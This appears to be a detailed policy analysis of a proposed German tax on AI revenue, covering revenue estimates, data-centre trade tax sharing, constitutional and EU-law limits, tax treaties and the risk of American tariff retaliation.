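Germany would probably do best to start with the locations used for VAT and add a rule based on place of use for large contracts. For the Munich contract, the choice between the two rules changes the tax by €43,200, which is enough to justify an annual declaration of licences. For a company with 20 licences, the entire tax at 3 percent is €144, which is too little to justify one.

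### What the tax might raise

A forecast would ideally start from each company's German revenue, but AI developers do not normally publish it. Anthropic disclosed its total revenue in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at $4.585 billion for 2025 and $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. 东方财富网 reported on 30 September that about a third of the 2025 revenue came from outside the United States and less than 20 percent came from subscriptions. Neither article gives a figure for Germany or Europe.

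The following calculation is only an illustration. It multiplies Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, almost $17 billion, by four and assumes that a third still comes from outside the United States. Germany accounts for roughly 6 percent of the world economy outside the United States, so 5 to 10 percent seems a reasonable range for its share of this foreign revenue. The last assumption, Anthropic's share of all taxable AI sales in Germany, is little more than a guess.

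| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annual revenue outside the United States | $22.6 billion | $22.6 billion |
| German share of that revenue | 5% | 10% |
| Anthropic's German revenue | $1.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Anthropic's share of taxable AI sales in Germany | one half | one quarter |
| All taxable AI sales in Germany | $2.3 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Tax at 3% | $68 million | $271 million |
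| Tax at 10% | $226 million | $904 million |

The calculation covers only subscriptions and metered access. It assumes that all the sellers exceed thresholds of €750 million worldwide and €50 million in Germany, and that the tax does not reduce sales. At $1.15 to the euro and the earlier figure of €20,000 per person, a 3 percent tax would pay to retrain between 3,000 and 12,000 people a year. Even in the high case, the tax would raise about a quarter of the €1 billion that a French-style digital services tax might raise in Germany.

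The choice of year affects the result more than the German share does. With Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the same method puts its German sales at $76 million to $153 million and its bill from a 3 percent tax at $2 million to $5 million. At the third-quarter pace, the bill would be $34 million to $68 million. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that revenue had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, which would raise the revenue from a 3 percent tax on the whole market to between $80 million and $320 million.

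The treatment of resellers matters most for companies near a threshold. If Amazon and Google had owed the tax on the 47 percent of sales made through partners, Anthropic's own German revenue in 2025 would have been between $40 million and $81 million. At the low end, Anthropic would have been below the €50 million threshold and owed nothing, although Amazon and Google might still have paid tax on their share of the sales. By late 2026, Anthropic would far exceed the threshold either way.

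The foreign share could also be misleading. If Anthropic records sales through Amazon as American because Amazon is the direct customer, the American figure includes some German use and the estimates are too low. A finance ministry could resolve this by asking the largest sellers and resellers, which already hold their customers' addresses and VAT numbers, for their sales to customers with German ones.

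### The plan for data-centre tax

The coalition's plan of 2 July 2026 would change how municipalities share the trade tax from data centres, which is a separate question about where tax revenue from AI should go. The Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) argues that data centres must be attractive to the municipalities that host them, which gain little because the tax is currently divided according to wages. The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, had examined the problem in *Gewerbesteuerliche Anreize für Gemeinden zur Ansiedlung von Rechenzentren* (December 2024).

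The finance ministry's draft income tax reform of 18 August includes a special rule for data-centre operators, according to the internet industry association eco (2026). Both eco and Bitkom support the rule's aim. Bitkom accepts in *Referentenentwurf eines EStReformG 2027* (2026) that municipalities should receive more because data centres also burden the places around them. The municipal association DStGB (2026) considers the rule only part of a solution and wants the government to examine further payments, like those wind and solar operators make to nearby communities.

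German law already has a special rule for dividing trade tax from wind farms among municipalities, which gives 90 percent of the weight to installed capacity and 10 percent to wages. Suppose a company owes €2 million in trade tax and pays 5 percent of its wages at its only data centre and the rest at its Frankfurt headquarters. Under the current rules, the data centre's municipality receives €100,000 and Frankfurt receives €1.9 million. If the wind-farm weights applied to data centres, the municipality would receive €1.81 million and Frankfurt €190,000.

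The company's total bill would stay at €2 million if both places charged the same rate. Municipalities set their own trade tax rates, so the total could fall if the money moved to a town with a lower rate. heise online's *Steuer-Coup gegen Bürgerproteste* (2026) describes the reform as a reshuffling of billions meant to reduce local resistance to data centres.

The government introduced its income tax bill in the Bundestag in September (Leersch, *Steuerreform mit Entlastung von zehn Milliarden Euro*, 2026), and the first debate followed on 8 October (dpa-AFX, *Steuerreform im Bundestag*, 2026). At an AI conference in Potsdam on 2 December, Thomas Jarzombek, a CDU politician and parliamentary state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, was still promising the municipalities' larger share as a future step (dpa-AFX, *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen*, 2026).

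The plan would not fund the retraining Wildberger proposes, because it brings the federal government no money and lets municipalities decide how to spend theirs. It also depends on the location of the machines, whereas a tax on AI revenue depends on where the customers are. A profitable data centre in Brandenburg that serves only French users pays German trade tax but would owe no German tax on AI revenue. If a data centre in Dublin serves users in Berlin, the company selling the AI would owe the new tax on its German sales, even though the data centre pays no German trade tax.

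## Limits set by the German constitution and EU law

Article 106 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lists the permitted types of tax and divides their revenue between the federation, the states and the municipalities, which receive the trade tax. Article 105 determines who may pass tax laws. Neither article mentions AI, so a tax on AI revenue would have to count as one of the listed types.

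### The nuclear fuel tax

In April 2017, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel and confirmed that the list is closed. From 2011 to 2016, power station operators owed €145 for each gram of uranium or plutonium they put into a reactor. One operator loaded about 664 kilograms of uranium in June 2011, paid €96.3 million and sued.

Parliament had called the charge a consumption tax, a type whose revenue goes entirely to the federation. The Federal Constitutional Court (2017) disagreed, because a consumption tax must fall on private spending and this one applied to something that was purely a means of production. The federation could not defend it as a new type of tax either. If parliament could invent taxes outside the constitution's list, it would be unclear whether the federation or the states were entitled to the revenue, and they could end up in dispute over it.

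In the full German text of its ruling, the court adds that a new business tax can reduce the revenue from an existing one (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2017). Suppose a company that pays 30 percent tax on its German profit also owes the federal government €1 million in AI tax. If it deducts the AI tax as a cost, its profit taxes fall by €300,000, and the states and municipalities bear part of that loss.

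Parliament still has a lot of freedom within the listed types. It has introduced consumption taxes on salt, playing cards, matches and light bulbs. A tax can also legally have very few payers, which matters for one aimed at a handful of AI companies.

Two judges, Huber and Müller, agreed that the nuclear fuel tax was void but would have allowed the federation to create new types of tax with the Bundesrat's consent, which it had not obtained for this one. Many legal scholars also thought the list was open. A government that relied on this view today would be counting on the court to change its position.

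Losing in court would be expensive for the state. The federation had to repay the €6.285 billion it had raised from the nuclear fuel tax. Germany's highest tax court had twice refused to let the operator withhold payment while the case continued. In 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court was still dealing with a claim for interest on €54.7 million of refunded tax. If the court struck down an AI tax that had raised €200 million a year for six years, the state would owe €1.2 billion that it might already have spent on retraining.

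A tax on AI revenues could comply with EU law and still fail under the German constitution. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that Germany's nuclear fuel tax was compatible with EU law (Gerichtshof der Europäischen Union, press release, *Die deutsche Kernbrennstoffsteuer ist mit dem Unionsrecht vereinbar*, 2015), but the tax failed in Germany two years later.

Parliament could add an AI tax to Article 106, but this would require two thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The coalition parties and the Greens together won 413 of the Bundestag's 630 seats in 2025, seven short of two thirds.

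### Consumption tax or transaction tax

A consumption tax would suit Wildberger's purpose because the federation would keep all the revenue. But AI developers earn much of their money from businesses, which use a model to produce something else, as a power station uses fuel. The Constitutional Court allows consumption taxes on goods that businesses use, provided the law intends private consumers to ultimately bear the cost. A government that promised to make the tech giants pay would weaken its claim to meet that condition. The traditional consumption tax also covers goods in everyday use, whereas access to a model is a service.

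Germany could not set a special, higher VAT rate for AI either, because the EU's VAT directive requires one standard rate for goods and services and allows exceptions only for lower rates. Most business customers would deduct the extra VAT anyway.

That leaves the transaction tax (*Verkehrsteuer*), which applies to a particular kind of deal, such as buying land. In November 2025 the Bundesfinanzhof (2025), Germany's highest tax court, upheld such a tax on online slot machines in a case brought by a company based in Malta. The organiser owes 5.3 percent of the player's stake after subtracting the tax itself, or €5.03 on a stake of €100.

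This tax resembles one on AI subscriptions because a customer in Germany pays a foreign company over the internet, and the company owes tax on the payment even if it has no German office and makes no profit. The Bundesfinanzhof also accepted that the tax restricts the company's freedom to carry on its business, a right that companies from other EU countries can invoke in Germany. Any reasonable public interest can justify such a restriction if the burden is proportionate. The aims here included fighting gambling addiction, so a court would have to decide afresh whether retraining justifies the burden of an AI tax.

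Revenue from the slot-machine tax goes to the states, and revenue from an AI transaction tax very probably would too. The federation may still pass such a tax if Germany needs a uniform rule. The Bundesfinanzhof thought the slot-machine tax met this condition, partly because organisers might otherwise have to file returns in all 16 states, a problem AI sellers would also face. But the Bundesrat would have to consent. Because the federation would have no claim to the money, Wildberger would have to persuade the states to pay for retraining or give the federation something in return.

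Lawyers disagree about whether a digital tax fits this type. The finance ministry's scientific advisers concluded in 2018 that the European Commission's digital tax matched nothing in Article 106. Straßburger agrees in *Besteuerung digitaler Geschäftstätigkeiten* (2019). He describes the Commission's tax as intended to tax companies' profits but calculated on their revenue, which makes it hard to classify.

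An AI tax would run into the same difficulty if the government presented it as a way to reach profits that Germany cannot otherwise tax. Charging it on each subscription or token invoice would bring it closer to the slot-machine tax. However, a threshold of €750 million in worldwide revenue would make it look like a tax on certain companies again, because the seller's revenue would determine whether a sale was taxable.

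### Corporation tax and a surcharge on it

In September 2025, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, parliament's research service, examined the constitutional options for a platform levy. Its paper does not discuss AI, but the same rules would apply to a tax on AI revenues. The service considers changes to the existing corporation tax possible, provided they respect the constitutional requirement of equal treatment.

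If parliament set a higher corporation tax rate only for AI companies, it would need a good reason to tax an AI developer more than a carmaker with the same profit in Germany. Calling a tax on revenue a corporation tax would not make it one, since courts classify a tax by its content.

The federation can also levy a surcharge on corporation tax. It keeps all the revenue and does not need the Bundesrat's consent. The surcharge must stay small, so that the federation does not drain a tax it shares with the states. The research service cites legal scholars who accept rates of 5.5, 7.5 or at most 10 percent of the underlying tax. The existing solidarity surcharge, introduced to help pay for German reunification, is already 5.5 percent, which may leave little room for a second one.

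The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2025) upheld the solidarity surcharge in March 2025 and held that such a surcharge requires a specific task that gives the federation an additional need for money. The federation must end or adjust the surcharge once that need has clearly disappeared. A large federal retraining programme could probably create such a need, and the court gives parliament considerable room to estimate the cost.

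The surcharge would suit the purpose well but would not reach most of the companies. In the earlier example, a foreign group's sales-support company reports €80,000 of profit in Germany. It owes 15 percent corporation tax, or €12,000, so a 5 percent surcharge on that tax would raise €600. If the group sold €100 million of AI subscriptions to German customers, a 3 percent revenue tax would raise €3 million.

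| Design | Who receives the money | Main legal problem in Germany | Reaches foreign sellers without a German establishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Federation | Mostly business use, and a service rather than a good | Yes |
| Transaction tax | States | Lawyers disagree about whether it fits the type | Yes |
| Higher corporation tax for AI companies | Federation and states | Equal treatment | No |
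| Surcharge on corporation tax | Federation | Small rate and a specific additional need | No |
| Special levy | A separate fund | AI sellers' responsibility for retraining | Yes |

### Earmarking and special levies

An AI tax would still be subject to the constitutional list if its proceeds were reserved for retraining, since a tax with a fixed purpose is still a tax. In 2004 the Constitutional Court did not object to the federation using energy tax revenue to support pension insurance. Earmarking could become unconstitutional only if it tied up so much of the budget that parliament lost its freedom to decide on spending. An AI tax raising a few hundred million euros would be far too small to have that effect.

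A special levy avoids the list because the federation can base it on its power to regulate the subject concerned. But the levy must pass a stricter test, which the Constitutional Court developed to stop governments from using levies to get around the rules on taxes. The table shows how this test would apply to AI providers who would have to finance retraining.

| Condition | AI providers paying for retraining |
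|---|---|
| The law pursues a purpose beyond raising money | Probably met, if it sets up a defined programme |
| The payers form a homogeneous group, clearly distinct from others | Doubtful if cloud providers and software firms pay alongside model developers |
| The group is evidently closer to the task than anyone else | Probably not met |
| The money benefits the group, at least indirectly | Doubtful for training in care or the trades |
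| The budget documents record the levy, and parliament reviews it regularly | Easy to meet |

The responsibility must exist before the levy, so Parliament cannot create it by declaring that AI companies should help. The film levy meets this condition, but AI sellers have no comparably close link to retraining.

A 1994 ruling suggests how the Constitutional Court might see this. Electricity customers had been paying a surcharge that kept German coal mines in business. The judges held that a secure energy supply was a concern of the general public, not a special responsibility of electricity customers, so the state had to pay for it from taxes. If electricity customers were not responsible for the source of their own power, the government could hardly argue that AI companies are responsible for the skills of the whole workforce.

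The Federal Constitutional Court has been more willing to accept training levies when employers pay them. In 1980 it accepted in principle that employers could have to finance apprenticeships through a special levy, though it struck down the law because the Bundesrat had not consented. In 2003 it upheld levies on care providers to pay for training geriatric nurses. AI developers do not need electricians in the way that care providers need trained nurses.

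A levy for courses in using AI would stand a better chance, since the developers would gain customers. The research service notes that an indirect benefit can be enough, even if others benefit too. It would still be unclear why AI sellers are closer to the task than the employers whose staff attend the courses. A levy on employers that replace staff with AI would match the court's precedents most closely, but it would no longer be a tax on AI revenue.

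### Whether an AI tax would be a second VAT

The CDU/CSU parliamentary group's main objection under EU law is that the VAT directive leaves no room for another transaction tax. The group raised it when the finance committee rejected the Greens' motion in June 2026, according to the Bundestag's committee report. It considered a digital tax possible only as a transaction tax, so if its argument were correct, Germany could not introduce a digital tax.

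The argument is too broad, because Germany already has other transaction taxes, such as those on insurance premiums and land purchases. Article 401 of the directive allows member states to introduce new taxes that cannot be characterised as turnover taxes. The Court of Justice interprets "turnover taxes" as taxes with the essential characteristics of VAT, of which it names four. The table compares these characteristics with a simple AI tax and with the version described earlier, in which each seller subtracts the tax its suppliers have paid.

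| Characteristic of VAT | Simple 3 percent AI tax | AI tax with a credit for earlier tax |
|---|---|---|
| Applies generally to goods and services | No | No |
| Is proportional to the price | Yes | Yes |
| Applies at every stage of production and distribution | Only to AI sales | Only to AI sales |
| Lets sellers deduct earlier tax, so that the consumer bears it | No | Largely yes |

In March 2020 the court decided a case that Vodafone's Hungarian subsidiary had brought against a special tax on telecommunications companies, which Hungary charged periodically on their total turnover from telecommunications services. The court found that the tax did not resemble VAT, because it did not apply at each stage of production and distribution and allowed no deduction for tax paid at earlier stages. The same reasoning could support a simple AI tax.

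The version with a credit is riskier because it works like VAT. Its legality would depend mainly on its narrow scope, which should still be enough because a tax on one kind of service is not a general tax on consumption.

The German courts have taken a similar view of narrow taxes. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2022) found that a hotel tax on overnight stays differs from VAT, which applies to all spending alike. The ruling applied a German rule on local taxes, so it does not settle the EU question. The Bundesfinanzhof did rule on EU law in the slot-machine case and found no breach of the VAT directive. But the directive expressly permits taxes on gambling and provides for exempting it from VAT, whereas customers already pay VAT on AI subscriptions.

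Cornelißen's levy on wages plus profits would also raise the question of whether it is a form of VAT, since it taxes the value a company adds. Italy has a regional business tax with a similar base, and in 2006 the Court of Justice held that it was not a form of VAT. Companies calculated it from their annual accounts, so it was not proportional to the price of any sale, and nothing ensured that consumers would bear it.

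German and EU law thus place different constraints on the design of an AI revenue tax. A charge on each sale is easier to defend as a transaction tax under the Basic Law, but a charge on a company's total annual receipts is easier to distinguish from VAT. The German constitutional obstacle is more serious, because the Constitutional Court treats the Basic Law's list of taxes as closed, while the Court of Justice has repeatedly approved taxes that share some features with VAT.

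### High thresholds and foreign companies

Most of the companies above a high threshold would be American, but many of them sell in Germany through Irish subsidiaries. EU law protects these subsidiaries from discrimination just as it protects Irish-owned companies. Vodafone complained of comparable discrimination under the Hungarian tax, because foreign-owned companies paid most of it.

Under the Hungarian tax, a company owed nothing on its first 500 million forints of turnover, 4.5 percent on the part between 500 million and 5 billion, and 6.5 percent on the rest. A company with 10 billion forints of turnover therefore paid 527.5 million, or about 5.3 percent.

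The Court of Justice found no discrimination. It held that member states may tax turnover progressively and that turnover is a neutral criterion and a relevant indicator of a company's ability to pay. Foreign-owned companies paid the most because they were the largest in the market. On the same day, the court applied this reasoning to Hungary's tax on retailers, which Tesco had challenged.

The court's remark about ability to pay does not fit AI developers with large losses, but the ruling gives governments considerable freedom to use revenue as a measure.

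An earlier case about the same retail tax had a different outcome. Hungary added together the turnover of linked companies before applying its steeply rising rates, so Hervis, a sports retailer belonging to an Austrian group, paid a much higher average rate than an independent shop of the same size. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that this could be indirect discrimination if most of the linked companies in the top band belonged to groups based in other member states.

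This ruling matters for digital taxes because their worldwide thresholds also count the whole group's revenue. Suppose two companies each sell €60 million of AI subscriptions in Germany. One belongs to a group with €5 billion of worldwide revenue and owes €1.8 million at a 3 percent rate. The other is independent and owes nothing. The first company could base a claim on the Hervis case, although the comparison is not exact because a German digital tax would have a single rate instead of Hungary's rising rates.

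A threshold that counted only each company's own German AI revenue would be safer under EU law. It would also be less useful to Wildberger, because it would treat Mistral and Black Forest Labs like any other company with the same German sales. A large group could try to stay below such a threshold by splitting its sales among subsidiaries.

The European Commission challenged similar taxes in Poland and Hungary, arguing that the low rates for smaller companies were illegal state aid. Poland's 2016 tax on retailers exempted the first 17 million złoty of monthly turnover, then charged 0.8 percent on turnover up to 170 million and 1.4 percent above that. Hungary had a progressive tax on advertising. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in both cases in March 2021.

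The judges held that member states may set progressive rates on turnover, and that these rates are part of the normal tax system rather than a favour to small companies. In the Hungarian case, they also accepted a temporary rule that let companies without a profit in 2013 deduct part of their earlier losses. This suggests that Germany could give some relief to loss-making AI developers.

The court left an exception for taxes that a state designs in a manifestly discriminatory way to get around the rules on state aid. If ministers said publicly that they had set a threshold to exempt Mistral and Black Forest Labs, their statements would be evidence against the law. They would do better to argue that taxing small sellers would raise too little to justify the administrative cost.

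### The safest legal basis

A directive that required every member state to tax AI revenue would give Germany the firmest legal basis for such a tax. Straßburger argues that the closed list of taxes does not apply when parliament carries out binding EU rules, because Article 23 of the Basic Law gives such rules priority over most of the constitution. The finance ministry's scientific advisers were less sure, and asked whether the German government may vote for a directive that would force parliament to pass a tax the Basic Law does not provide for.

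Straßburger answers that the ban on inventing taxes is not one of the few principles that the EU cannot override. He adds that the ban exists to stop the federation and the states from taking revenue from each other, and that the EU has no reason to take their revenue because it cannot keep the money. Costa's plan to give the new levy to the EU budget weakens the second argument but not the first, which does not depend on who receives the revenue.

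Straßburger also doubts the legal basis the Commission chose in 2018. Article 113 of the EU treaty covers indirect taxes, which the legislature intends companies to pass on to others, but the Commission wanted the digital groups to bear the cost. He thinks Article 115, which covers laws that affect the single market, is more suitable. Both articles require unanimity, so switching to Article 115 would not make a directive easier to adopt.

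A directive would override the list of taxes in Article 106 only for the taxes the directive required. Costa's draft leaves out AI subscriptions, so if Germany added them on its own, that part of the tax would still have to fit the list.

A transaction tax on each sale has the best prospects of any purely German tax on AI revenue, provided the Bundesrat consents and the states receive the money. Whether it would survive depends mainly on how the disagreement about Article 106 is resolved. A change to corporation tax would avoid that dispute, but Germany could then tax only the profits its tax treaties allow.

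## Tax treaties and American trade retaliation

Germany has tax treaties with the United States and Ireland, the countries from which the largest AI developers sell to German customers. If a German tax on AI revenue fell under these treaties, Germany could not collect it from a seller without a permanent establishment in Germany. Germany could collect a tax outside the treaties, but companies might then pay tax on the same business in two countries. The United States could retaliate in either case, and President Trump has threatened 100 percent tariffs against countries that tax American digital companies.

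### Which taxes the treaties cover

Germany's tax treaty with the United States dates from 1989, and the two countries revised it in 2006. It lists the German taxes it covers, namely income tax, corporation tax, trade tax and a wealth tax that Germany no longer levies, and it extends to later taxes that are identical or substantially similar. Germany's 2011 treaty with Ireland also contains a general definition from the OECD's model treaty, which includes taxes on income or parts of income, however a state collects them.

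Under the article on business profits, a company's profits are subject to a covered tax only in its home country, unless the company does business in the other country through a permanent establishment. Under the separate article that defines this term, an agent counts only if the agent regularly concludes contracts in the company's name. If a company has a permanent establishment in Germany, Germany may tax only the profit attributable to that establishment.

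Suppose an Irish company sells €100 million of AI subscriptions to German customers and makes €2 million of profit on them. If it has no establishment in Germany, it owes no German tax on that profit. If it had a Berlin office that accounted for €500,000 of the profit, it would owe about €150,000 at a rate of 30 percent. A 3 percent tax on the revenue would raise €3 million, but only if the German-Irish tax treaty does not cover that tax.

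### Whether a revenue tax escapes the treaties

Governments with digital taxes argue that these are not taxes on income, so tax treaties do not cover them. A digital tax is based on the price of the service, much as Germany's insurance tax is based on the premium rather than on what the insurer earns. None of the German taxes listed in Germany's tax treaty with the United States is calculated this way.

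Critics reply that a digital tax is effectively an income tax. Germany's 15 percent withholding tax on licence fees also usually applies to the full payment, yet the treaties treat it as an income tax. Politicians also tend to defend digital taxes by pointing out how little profit tax the companies pay, as the Greens did with their 3.4 percent estimate. The critics' argument is stronger under the Irish treaty because that treaty's definition is broader.

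The comparison with the withholding tax is imperfect, because Germany uses that tax to collect income tax from foreign recipients, while German recipients pay ordinary tax on the same income. An AI tax would also apply to German sellers, in addition to their corporation tax. If Germany charged it on each sale, at the same rate for domestic and foreign sellers, the tax would probably fall outside both treaties. That design is also the most likely to be compatible with the Basic Law.

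Relief for sellers with low profits, such as the British rule for low margins or the Polish credit for corporation tax, would make a German AI tax look more like a tax on profit. That would weaken the argument that tax treaties do not cover it. Using corporation tax law, as the Greens suggest, would clearly place the tax under the treaties. No German court has ruled on whether the treaties cover a digital tax, because Germany has never had one.

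The OECD's model treaty also bans discrimination in taxes of every kind, including revenue taxes, but this would probably not help the American companies much. The ban prevents a state from treating companies worse because they are foreign or foreign-owned. A revenue threshold applies to all companies, even if most of those above it are American.

### The price of staying outside

When a treaty covers a tax, the company's home country must normally credit the foreign tax or exempt the foreign income. The treaty does not require this relief for taxes it does not cover. The table shows the difference for an American company that earns €10 million of profit on €100 million of direct sales to German customers. The American tax rate is 21 percent.

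| | German profit tax, credited in the US | German revenue tax, only deducted in the US |
|---|---|---|
| German tax | €3.00 million | €3.00 million |
| American tax | €0 | €1.47 million |
| Total | €3.00 million | €4.47 million |
| Share of profit | 30% | 44.7% |

In the second case, the company subtracts the €3 million from its taxable profit and pays American tax on the remaining €7 million. The company also could not ask the two tax authorities to settle the overlap under the treaty. The United States collects less than before in both cases, so its treasury has its own reason to object.

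If a court found that the treaties did cover the tax, parliament could still override them. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed such overrides in December 2015, in a case about a man who had worked in Turkey. Germany had taxed his Turkish wages, which its treaty with Turkey exempted, because he had not shown that he had paid Turkish tax on them. The court reasoned, with one judge dissenting, that a treaty becomes German law through an ordinary statute, which parliament can change with a later one.

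A German law overriding a tax treaty would bind German tax offices and courts but would still breach the treaty, and the other country could terminate it. German companies would then lose the treaty's protection. Under the treaty with the United States, a German parent company that meets the conditions can receive a $100 million dividend from its American subsidiary without paying American withholding tax. Without the treaty, it would pay $30 million at the ordinary American rate of 30 percent, far more than many AI developers would owe Germany under a 3 percent tax.

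### The American cases against digital taxes

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs or other measures if the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a practice is "unreasonable" if it is unfair and inequitable, even if it doesn't break international law. A German tax that complied with EU law and the treaties could therefore still lead to tariffs.

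USTR first used this power against a digital tax in France. In December 2019 it found that the French tax discriminated against American companies because the choice of services and thresholds caught mainly American groups. As evidence, it also cited French politicians who had called the measure a "GAFA" tax, after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. USTR also objected that France taxed revenue instead of profit, reached companies without a permanent establishment, and applied the tax retroactively.

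In June 2020 USTR opened investigations into Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU, India, Indonesia, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom (Crowell & Moring, *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes*, 2020). In January 2021 it reached similar findings on the six countries that had a tax in force, including Austria and Italy. It dropped the other four cases because those jurisdictions had not adopted a tax.

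The United States suspended the tariffs before they took effect. It had announced a 25 percent tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, such as cosmetics and handbags, in July 2020, and 25 percent tariffs on about $2.1 billion of goods from the other six countries in June 2021. The Austrian goods on that list were worth only about $65 million a year, so the tariff would have cost some $16 million a year, about a sixth of what Austria's tax raised in 2022.

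In October 2021 Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom reached a truce with the United States that let them keep their digital taxes until Amount A took effect. They would later credit companies for part of what they had paid. The truce expired in mid-2024, before Amount A had taken effect. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that wants stronger action against digital taxes, complains that the United States suspended its retaliation for talks that have yet to produce results.

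A German AI tax would give USTR evidence similar to that in the French case. If the tax covered only subscriptions and metered access and had a worldwide threshold of €750 million, nearly all the companies paying it would be American, while Mistral and Black Forest Labs would owe nothing. USTR could also cite Wildberger's praise for those two companies. Including bundled software would extend the tax to SAP and make it look less one-sided.

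### The pressure of 2025

In February 2025, a month into his second term, Trump returned to digital taxes with a memorandum that also targeted the EU's rules for large platforms, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). In August he threatened new tariffs on any country with such taxes or rules.

Canada's 3 percent digital tax applied retroactively from 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Canada announced two days later that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. Trump still raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 percent in August, and he ended the talks again in October over a television advertisement.

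Canada had more to lose than Germany would, because it sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, compared with about a tenth for Germany. But Canada's experience shows that Washington can use trade talks as well as tariffs to put pressure on a government, and that dropping the tax may not bring lasting relief.

Congress considered another form of retaliation in section 899 of a tax bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The section targeted countries with digital taxes or certain other taxes that the House considered unfair. It would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from those countries by 5 percentage points a year, up to 20 points above the normal rate. A German shareholder who owed $150 on a $1,000 dividend under the treaty would have owed $200 in the first year. The increase would itself have overridden the treaty, which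 American law also permits.

Congress dropped section 899 at the end of June, after the G7 countries, including Germany, agreed to exempt American corporate groups from parts of the global minimum tax. The G7 left digital taxes for later talks, so Congress could revive section 899 against a German AI tax without contradicting that agreement.

### The minimum tax and its American exemption

Under the global minimum tax, a large group should pay at least 15 percent on its profits in each country. If it pays less, its home country can collect the difference from the parent company. If the home country does not, other countries where the group operates can collect it. Suppose an American group has €1 billion of profit in a tax haven and pays 5 percent there. The missing 10 percent comes to €100 million, and Germany could have claimed a share based on the group's German staff and physical assets.

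The OECD agreement of January 2026 exempts American groups from both of these ways of collecting the difference, on the ground that the United States has its own minimum tax. Low-tax countries can still raise their own tax on local profits to 15 percent, as Ireland does. According to the Bundestag finance committee's report, the Greens told the committee that American law in fact lets companies pay much less than 15 percent.

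The exemption affects the German debate because the CDU/CSU relied on the minimum tax as an alternative to new measures. Parliament abolished Germany's "licence barrier", which limited how much a company could deduct for licence fees paid to a related company in a low-tax regime abroad, and the Greens want it back. The CDU/CSU answered in the committee that the barrier was unnecessary if the minimum tax worked, because both used a 15 percent limit. It added that nobody had shown that billions in untaxed profits were flowing to the United States. The coalition promised, however, to evaluate the abolition.

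The exemption strengthens the Greens' case for acting against profit shifting but does little to support an AI tax in particular. The licence barrier would apply only to a German company that sells subscriptions and deducts the fees it pays to its parent. If the Irish subsidiary sells directly to German customers, no German company deducts such fees, so the barrier has nothing to limit. The minimum tax would raise nothing from a developer whose whole group makes a loss.

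### What the EU promised the United States

In July 2025 the EU and the United States agreed on a tariff ceiling of 15 percent for most European goods, and set out the details in a joint statement on 21 August. They promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay for the traffic they send over European networks. Both sides also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

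The statement does not mention digital taxes. A German AI tax would depend on sales instead of traffic, so it would not be a network fee. It would also not be a customs duty if it applied to domestic sellers too. However, the United States could call it an unjustified digital trade barrier, a term the statement does not define.

American officials kept up the pressure after the agreement. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that in December 2025 USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI. Transport Topics' *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* also names Siemens. American retaliation against a German AI tax could therefore hurt Mistral even if the company fell below the tax's threshold.

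The EU gave final approval to the trade deal in late June 2026. A day later Trump wrote that any country imposing a digital tax would face a 100 percent tariff on all its goods, and that this would override trade deals (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). He was responding to European countries that he said were about to introduce such taxes (South China Morning Post, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax*, 2026). Earlier that month he had threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine unless France gave up its digital tax.

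The European Commission called the threat unjustified and promised to respond "swiftly and decisively", as Kurier's *Trump droht Europäern wegen Steuer mit Zöllen von 100 Prozent* (2026) reported in German. The EU conducts trade policy for all its members, so Germany could not retaliate with its own tariffs and would need the support of countries that may not want an AI tax.

### Tariff powers in late 2026

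Trump can no longer impose such a tariff overnight under emergency law. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers act he had used does not authorise tariffs (EY, 2026). The administration has since relied on other laws.

| Power | What it allows | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers act | No tariffs | The Supreme Court ruled in February |
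| Section 122 | Up to 15% for 150 days | A trade court ruled against the 10% tariff in May; new tariffs replaced it in July |
| Section 301 | Tariffs, fees or restrictions after an investigation | The main power in use |
| Section 232 | Tariffs on particular goods on national security grounds | In force for steel, cars and other goods |
| Section 338 | Up to 50% against countries that discriminate against American commerce | A 1930 law that presidents long left unused |

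The trade court ruled on 7 May, according to Japan's trade promotion agency (JETRO, 2026). The tariffs that followed on 24 July apply to 60 economies and rest on a Section 301 finding that those economies do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. For EU goods, the new tariff and the ordinary duty together come to 10 percent, unless the ordinary duty is already higher, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, says goods with a Section 232 tariff, such as cars and steel, are exempt. The European Commission said the result was in line with the 2025 deal (RANE, 2026).

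On 25 November USTR proposed further tariffs on 14 economies because of excess capacity in manufacturing. The total tariff on EU goods would rise from 10 to 15 percent, or from $100,000 to $150,000 on a German machine worth $1 million. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that USTR considers cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals the most affected European industries. Comments are due by 5 January 2027, and a hearing follows on 25 January.

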